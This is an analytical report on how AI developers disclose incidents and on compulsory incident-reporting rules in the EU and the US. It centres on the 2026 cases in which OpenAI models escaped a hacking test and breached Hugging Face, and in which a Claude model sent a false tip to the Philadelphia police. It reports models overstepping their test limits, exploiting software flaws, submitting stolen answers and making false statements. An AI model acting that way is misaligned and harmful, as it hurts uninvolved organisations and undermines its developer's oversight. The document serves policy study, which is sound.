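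Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It said it didn't name the organisations in its report because some of them asked it not to. Omitting the names spares them embarrassment and avoids pointing attackers to weak websites, but other organisations with the same weaknesses can't tell from the report that they should check.

The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the department that received a false tip from Claude Haiku 4.5. In a test on 18 July, the model had to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It filled in a form on the department's site for unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the department didn't know about this until Anthropic told it. Officers then found the tip in the site's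 records, where it had been marked as spam. It had never reached investigators.

Hugging Face had caught its intruder, but the police had no reason to look for the sender of the tip, which a spam filter had blocked. The tip gave no name or contact details, so only Anthropic's records could show where it came from. If the filter had let it through, detectives might have spent weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist.

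The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* indicates that Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it, on 7 October. Faster reporting alone could therefore have removed only about a ninth of the delay.

Nine days is still a long time to hold back a message that would have fitted into one paragraph. Anthropic stopped the test that had produced the tip and added a check for future ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. ITmedia says Anthropic notified the police on 8 October, after completing a technical review. That is the date the two sides met. Anthropic could have told the police on 28 September to ignore the tip and explained the rest later. OpenAI's first message to Hugging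 Face about the credentials was no more complete than such a message would have been.

Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". This seems fair for a tip that nobody read, but it went unread only because of a spam filter.

### Investigations and lawsuits

The disclosures brought both companies legal trouble. On the day of Anthropic's October report, the Trump administration said it now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had begun investigating both companies in the summer. It sent them civil subpoenas on 14 October, each more than 50 pages long, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*.

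CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC also asked for marketing materials, so it may be comparing what the companies promised with what happened. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an unnamed source who said the FTC also planned to seek testimony from top executives at both companies.

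The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says the lawsuit is "completely without merit". Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, though it isn't clear how much of their case concerns the breach.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, but may wait until January. Publicly, the Commission has said only that it asked for information and is assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission sent each company two requests and received the answers on 24 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies,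 and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide sales.

### Whether investigations discourage disclosure

What happened to OpenAI and Anthropic might lead other companies to disclose less. The two companies' own publications gave regulators, lawyers and journalists much of what they needed, while a rival that kept quiet about similar incidents has received no 50-page subpoena for them. Lawyers may also tell engineers not to write frank accounts of what went wrong, because an investigator could later demand them, and future victims would then learn less. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that companies that use such incidents for marketing are "playing with fire" and that a victim's criminal complaint could lead to prosecution.

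The effect depends on how likely others are to find out. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company $50 million in legal fees and lost business, while hiding it costs $200 million if it comes out and nothing if it doesn't. A company that cares only about money will hide the incident if the chance of discovery is below 25%. If regulators treated prompt disclosure more leniently, reducing its cost to $20 million, that threshold would fall to 10%.

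These amounts are invented, but the two July incidents fall at opposite ends of the range. Hugging Face had OpenAI's hostname and had already announced the breach, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its part secret for long. The Philadelphia tip was anonymous and in a spam folder, and almost nobody could have traced it. Investigations are most likely to discourage disclosure in cases like the Philadelphia one.

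Anthropic disclosed the tip anyway, about a week after the FTC had confirmed that it was investigating. In September, OpenAI had also published six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models. So the investigations haven't stopped either company from disclosing problems so far. Companies have other reasons to be open, such as fear that an employee will talk, and some of their managers presumably think victims deserve to know. But both companies were already under close scrutiny, and a smaller developer that nobody is watching might choose not to disclose.

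The case for investigating is also strong. The people whose systems the models entered hadn't agreed to take part in a test, and a developer shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by publishing a blog post. Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI left the warning signs from May out of its first statement and published them only after weeks of public pressure. A regulator can demand documents that a company would rather not publish and check whether its public account is complete.

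Regulators could keep much of this benefit without punishing openness by reducing penalties for companies that notify victims quickly and reserving the harshest ones for companies that hide what they know. A developer that never searches its records could still escape the harshest penalties, because it could truthfully say that it knows of no incidents. Anthropic found its cases only because it went back through months of old tests, so investigators would also need to ask developers how they searched.

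## Compulsory incident reporting in the European Union and the United States

Most of what outsiders know about the July break-ins comes from accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face chose to publish. The EU, three American states and the US Congress have passed laws that make some reports compulsory, but the laws put the duty on different companies. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI developed the models, Hugging Face was the victim, and JFrog made a program whose flaws the models exploited. The state laws apply to developers, the federal law for critical infrastructure applies to victims, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to the makers of flawed products.

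| Law | Who reports | Trigger | First deadline | Recipient | May the recipient pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure | National authority | Yes, to the European Commission |
| EU AI Act, code of practice | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Yes, under confidentiality rules |
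| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The product's manufacturer | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident | 24 hours | National response team and ENISA | Yes, to other national teams |
| California SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Yes, to state bodies and the federal government |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier AI developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, to other governmental entities |
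| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier AI developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Yes, to state bodies and the federal government |
| US CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure operators | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom | CISA | Yes, to federal agencies |

The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The reporting duty under CIRCIA, a 2022 federal act, begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect.

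### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report these incidents. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists accountability and the early detection of risks as the aims.

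A business that uses a high-risk system, such as a hospital, must also report any serious incident it finds, first to the system's provider and then to the authorities. The bank with the poisoned fraud model would have no such duty, because the Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out fraud detection. However, EU banks must report major IT incidents under separate rules.

Article 73 may have little effect for some time. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes an amendment of July 2026 that gives companies longer to meet some of the Act's requirements. The new dates for high-risk systems are December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The reporting duty is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it applies to few systems until companies must classify their systems as high-risk.

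Article 55 matters more for leading AI developers, because it requires them to report serious incidents involving their most capable general-purpose models. The details are in a code of practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance in other ways, and the Commission could enforce the rules only from 2 August 2026. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories.

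The code's text, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows a developer two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The time starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the response. The developer can later add a root cause analysis and data on related "near misses", in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. It must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

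These duties apply whether a model runs on the developer's servers or the customer's. Developers who sign the code must also tell customers and users how to report incidents to the developer, so the wholesaler whose assistant leaked a customer list should be able to find out where to report the leak.

### Exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, its Article 14 has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security.

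Suppose the maker of an office program learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that thieves are exploiting a prompt injection vulnerability in the program's built-in assistant. The maker must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notice by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is instead due within a month of the fuller notice.

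Under the Act, manufacturers report through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to both ENISA and a national incident-response team, which normally forwards it to the teams in other countries where the product is sold. The national team can delay forwarding it for security reasons, for example if a fix is nearly ready. A collection of unpatched flaws would attract thieves, as critics said of Gold Eagle, but a leak here would reveal less because attackers are already exploiting the flaws that manufacturers must report.

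Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. The state AI laws do not require this, although users can often limit the damage.

EchoLeak wouldn't have required a report, because nobody is known to have used it against a real victim. The reporting requirement fits Langflow much better, since people download the program and attackers have used 12 of its flaws. But a volunteer project has lighter duties than a company that sells software, and no manufacturer has to report exploitation it doesn't know about. Langflow's makers might learn of an attack from a security company's blog, as CISA apparently did.

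The Act covers hosted AI services only in part. It treats processing on a server as part of a product if the product needs that processing to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it. A chatbot available only through a website is probably not covered, but the same chatbot with a phone app may be, because the app can't answer without the server. If a small company builds an app around a model it rents, the model itself probably isn't covered. A separate EU directive, NIS2, requires many cloud providers to report significant incidents.

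The Act doesn't make clear whether the JFrog flaws would count as actively exploited. A vulnerability counts if a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, and the Act's introductory text excludes flaws that people find through good-faith testing. OpenAI's models exploited JFrog's program during a test, but they went beyond the test's limits, and OpenAI's staff had no malicious intent. The Act's reporting duty did not yet apply in July. If the same thing happened today, JFrog's lawyers could argue either way about whether a model that exceeds its test's limits is a malicious actor. JFrog would be safer reporting the flaws, since victims need the same repair in either case.

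### Three state laws and a federal rule

California's SB 53 was the first of the three state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same core template. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, five days before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

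All three laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, even if they have not released it. The reports can be very short. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists the required contents: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

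The deadlines start at slightly different times. California's 15 days run from the discovery of a critical safety incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours can also start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the developer can't gain time by delaying a formal decision. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same test.

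New York and Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one. These fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers must report too. For a company just above that threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, while the maximum EU fine of 3% would be at least $15 million.

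Large developers must also send each state regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, whether or not an incident has occurred. A summary could have alerted California to the agent that OpenAI's staff caught using the internet in late May, but only if the company had recognised the problem and included it in an assessment.

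The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) covers attacks on organisations that provide essential services, whether or not AI was involved. CISA's draft rule of April 2024 would apply to roughly 316,000 organisations. They would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident once they reasonably believe it has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final rule and set a new target of May 2026. There was still no final rule in early 2026, so operators should check whether one has taken effect before relying on the draft.

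A hospital attacked through a vulnerable Langflow server might have to report under this rule, but a wholesaler probably wouldn't, because its business isn't critical infrastructure. CIRCIA also gives unusually strong protection to companies that report. Government bodies generally can't penalise a company using information obtained solely from its report, and nobody can sue a company just for reporting.

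### Did the Hugging Face breach count?

In July 2026, only California's law was in force, but all three states define a critical safety incident the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied that definition to the breach in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. Two of these are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model, each of which must result in death or injury. OpenAI lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but nobody was hurt, so neither category applies.

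The third category is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised. The laws define this as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain behaviour by a model, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading the developer's control. The breach closely fits both of these descriptions, but the attacker opened five datasets and read some technical records, which is far less than $1 billion in damage.

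This leaves the fourth category, which requires no injury or damage but has three elements, all of which must be present.

**Deception.** The model must have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think this may be true, because the models bypassed their restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information. But the models may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and public accounts in July didn't show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Also, handing in stolen answers may deceive the developer about a test score, but the law concerns deception that gets around controls or monitoring. Breaking out through a software flaw does get around a control, but it isn't obviously deceptive.

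The state laws don't define deception, whereas the EU code defines it to include behaviour that involves evading oversight in pursuit of a goal. The deception element would be much easier to satisfy if an American court used a similar definition, but it doesn't have to.

The behaviour must have happened outside an evaluation designed to produce it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, with some safeguards switched off. Arnold and Llerena think this requirement is arguably met, because the test was meant to produce hacking in a controlled environment, not an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that a test of hacking ability is designed to produce hacking, but that reply seems weak because "this behavior" in the law refers to deceiving the developer, not to hacking.

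**Increased catastrophic risk.** The behaviour must demonstrate a "materially increased" risk of the mass injuries or damage in the definition. Arnold and Llerena find this the hardest element to satisfy. They accept that the models' abilities make the possible consequences worse, but the same is true of most improvements in AI, and the harm here was small. The opposite view is also reasonable, because the models did two of the things that the law lists as routes to catastrophe, against a company that had no part in the test. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien (2026), in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the breach a warning that more significant incidents are likely, but they think it probably falls below the state thresholds.

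A duty to report is unlikely even if each of the three elements is fairly plausible, because all three must be met. If a lawyer gives the first a 50% chance of being met, the second 80% and the third 30%, and treats them as independent, the chance of a duty is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 12%. The lawyer's estimates would also depend on facts that only an investigation could establish. Arnold and Llerena object that the duty shouldn't depend on a company knowing whether its model deceived it, because finding that out is part of the purpose of reporting.

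The EU code is somewhat clearer, because its five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks. But the AI Act takes precedence over the code, and its definition of a serious incident requires harm. The Act also excludes research and testing on a model before its release, and at least one of the models was unreleased. The Commission may have to settle both points if it opens proceedings against OpenAI.

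If each set of rules had been in force and had applied, and the time had started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its models to the breach, the first reports would have been due on these dates:

| Rules | First report due |
|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | 23 July |
| EU code of practice | 25 July |
| California | 4 August |

OpenAI announced its part in the breach on 21 July, before any of these deadlines, and its statement contained more than the few facts the state laws require.

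### What a duty adds, and what it can discourage

Arnold and Llerena argue that a duty to report is still necessary because companies know far more about their models than governments do and may not want to share what they know. They add that, under a voluntary system, a company that discloses an incident attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. The events of 2026 support both points. OpenAI's first statement left out the warning signs from May, and the two companies that disclosed break-ins received subpoenas.

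The existing state laws would do little about this. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a useful report should answer, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long detection took, and whether the developer had seen similar incidents before. The state laws don't require reports to answer any of these. The EU code would require more. OpenAI would have to analyse the root cause and include connected near misses, which could well cover the events of May. OpenAI's first update would have been due by 22 August. It published its technical report on 26 August, so voluntary disclosure under public pressure was nearly as fast. A company would have felt less of that pressure if its victim hadn't already announced the breach.

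Reporting deadlines also don't address the longest delays, because under all of these laws they count only from when the company knows or suspects that an incident has occurred. Anthropic and OpenAI both took far longer to notice what their models had done in July than to tell the people affected. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was too minor to require a report under any of these laws.

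A duty to report incidents could make companies look less closely for them. If finding an incident creates a legal obligation, a manager may decide not to search old records. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in rules that apply only when a company assesses a risk, because the company can skip the assessment or do it badly. The state laws create this incentive because they require summaries of "any assessment" of risk from internal use. They limit the problem by also requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess such risks.

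Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor must check whether a developer follows the rules on frameworks, which include identifying critical safety incidents, but the audit doesn't expressly cover the separate section on reporting those incidents. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer has a good procedure for finding incidents without checking whether it reported each one.

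Liability can also make companies say less. Illinois developers must send their reports to the attorney general, the only official who can sue them for penalties under the law. New York's office must consider forwarding reports to its attorney general. Lawyers who know this will probably put as little as possible in the "short and plain statement." CIRCIA requires reports but restricts their use against the sender. It would make sense for the states to copy this, as long as investigators could still obtain the same facts in other ways.

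At NIST's workshop in May, the Frontier Model Forum presented a list of pitfalls that included three warnings about compulsory reporting. The Forum represents companies that would have to report, but each warning can be compared with what has happened since.

Sharing information voluntarily may accidentally trigger a duty to report. The risk is small under current US state laws, because the jailbreaks and signs of copying that Forum members exchange fall far short of the definition of a critical safety incident. It would grow if legislators lowered the threshold, and it is already greater under the EU code, where a reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger the duty.

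The Forum also warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Early reports can be wrong, and OpenAI and Hugging Face at first published materially different accounts of how the attack worked. The laws mostly deal with this by letting companies report in stages. California, New York and Illinois accept amended reports, and a developer following the EU code can state which facts it doesn't have yet.

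The strongest of the three warnings is that a duty to report doesn't give anyone the ability to respond. The state agencies must review the reports, but the laws don't require them to warn anyone. A direct message about stolen credentials helped Hugging Face, one day after OpenAI's alert went off. A report to California's emergency office, which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes, would have been a poor substitute. Covino and colleagues want federal and state agencies to become better at receiving, checking and assessing such reports.

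Compulsory reports are better than direct contact for obtaining facts that a company would prefer to keep quiet, though not for urgent warnings. Arnold and Llerena propose reports suited to obtaining such facts. Developers would have to report a wider range of events, including unexpected behaviour and security failures, but most reports could be brief, periodic and partly anonymous. Agencies could ask for more when they needed it.

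A wider reporting duty could produce more reports than an agency can read. If five developers each reported 400 minor escapes from test limits a year, an office that spent two hours on each report would need 4,000 hours, or more than two full-time employees. That is affordable if the office has a source of funding, and New York and Illinois have one because they charge large developers for the cost of running their laws. New York's office can also consider additional reporting requirements without a new law.

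Nobody outside the companies knows how many such escapes there are. Covino and colleagues suggest that Congress ask every leading developer how often its models exceeded their authorised limits in the past year, and how many of those events it disclosed. Comparing the two figures would show how many events go unreported when disclosure is voluntary.

### The White House task force

Covino and colleagues found no federal requirement to report incidents involving AI models that companies use internally. The administration's October demand that AI companies notify affected parties doesn't fill this gap, because companies would be notifying victims rather than the government.

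On 4 October 2026, the US president announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. It is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). After the first meeting, its chair, Jay Clayton, announced three subcommittees: one on working with infrastructure operators, one on incident reporting and response, and one on law enforcement (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*).

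Members at the 12 November meeting hoped to encourage banks, energy companies, emergency services and other operators to report without legal fears. Emil Michael, a vice chair and the Defense Department's technology chief, described progress on the national reporting standards for AI developers. EconoTimes, whose account of the meeting comes from Reuters, says these were possible approaches, not an adopted rule or a new legal protection. The 2015 Act already protects some of this sharing, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

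Under the two proposals, infrastructure operators would get encouragement and some form of legal protection, while AI developers would get standards that could be voluntary or binding. This makes some sense, because a power company is usually the victim of an attack and a developer may have caused one. But a hospital that ignored an update for a year is partly responsible if an attack harms its patients, so the protection shouldn't cover everything a victim did before the attack.

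CISA has no visible part in the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA runs the voluntary channel that the 2015 Act protects, and it will receive the compulsory reports under CIRCIA. If the task force designs a separate system, a bank could have to report one attack to two parts of the government, in two formats, while still trying to stop it.

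### Passing reports from one government to another

An incident report filed with one government may not reach everyone who could use it. California and Illinois allow their agencies to send reports to the state's governor, legislature and other agencies, and to the federal government, but neither state lists other states or foreign countries as recipients. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which seems to include California and might include the EU.

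The quarterly summaries of internal risks are harder to pass on. New York can share them, but the lists of what California and Illinois can share include only incident reports and, in California, reports from employees. Both states also let only staff with a specific need to know see the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find these limits confusing, because the summaries may contain the first sign of a danger to national security, and the federal government has far more expertise in such dangers than a state emergency agency.

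The restrictions protect sensitive information. A summary could reveal an unreleased model's capabilities to a rival or a foreign intelligence service, and every additional copy is another one to steal. All three states exempt incident reports from their own public-records laws, but they can't exempt a copy held by a federal agency from the federal Freedom of Information Act. That act's exemption for trade secrets would probably cover much of the copy, though the developer couldn't be sure in advance.

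Federal standards could reduce what some states learn. All three laws let developers comply by following an approved federal reporting rule instead. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of each federal report when they file it. California and Illinois have no such requirement, so if the task force's standards became an approved rule, their agencies might depend on the federal government to tell them about incidents in their own states.

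The public will get only anonymized, aggregated yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. So few companies build frontier models that one unusual incident could reveal which developer was involved, and an agency may have to leave out the most useful details to preserve anonymity.

Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with foreign authorities, including American ones, only if those authorities have signed confidentiality arrangements with them. They expect the EU's AI Office to receive reports that would be useful to American security, possibly before most American laws produce any. The US government could therefore end up asking the EU for information about incidents at American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

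Such an agreement would have to specify what each side may do with the reports. A developer will write more cautiously for the AI Office if it expects the FTC to read the same document, and the Commission may not want to reveal evidence from an open investigation. The two sides could start by sharing the technical details that help defenders, such as the flaw a model exploited and the addresses it connected from, and leave out each company's explanation of who was at fault.
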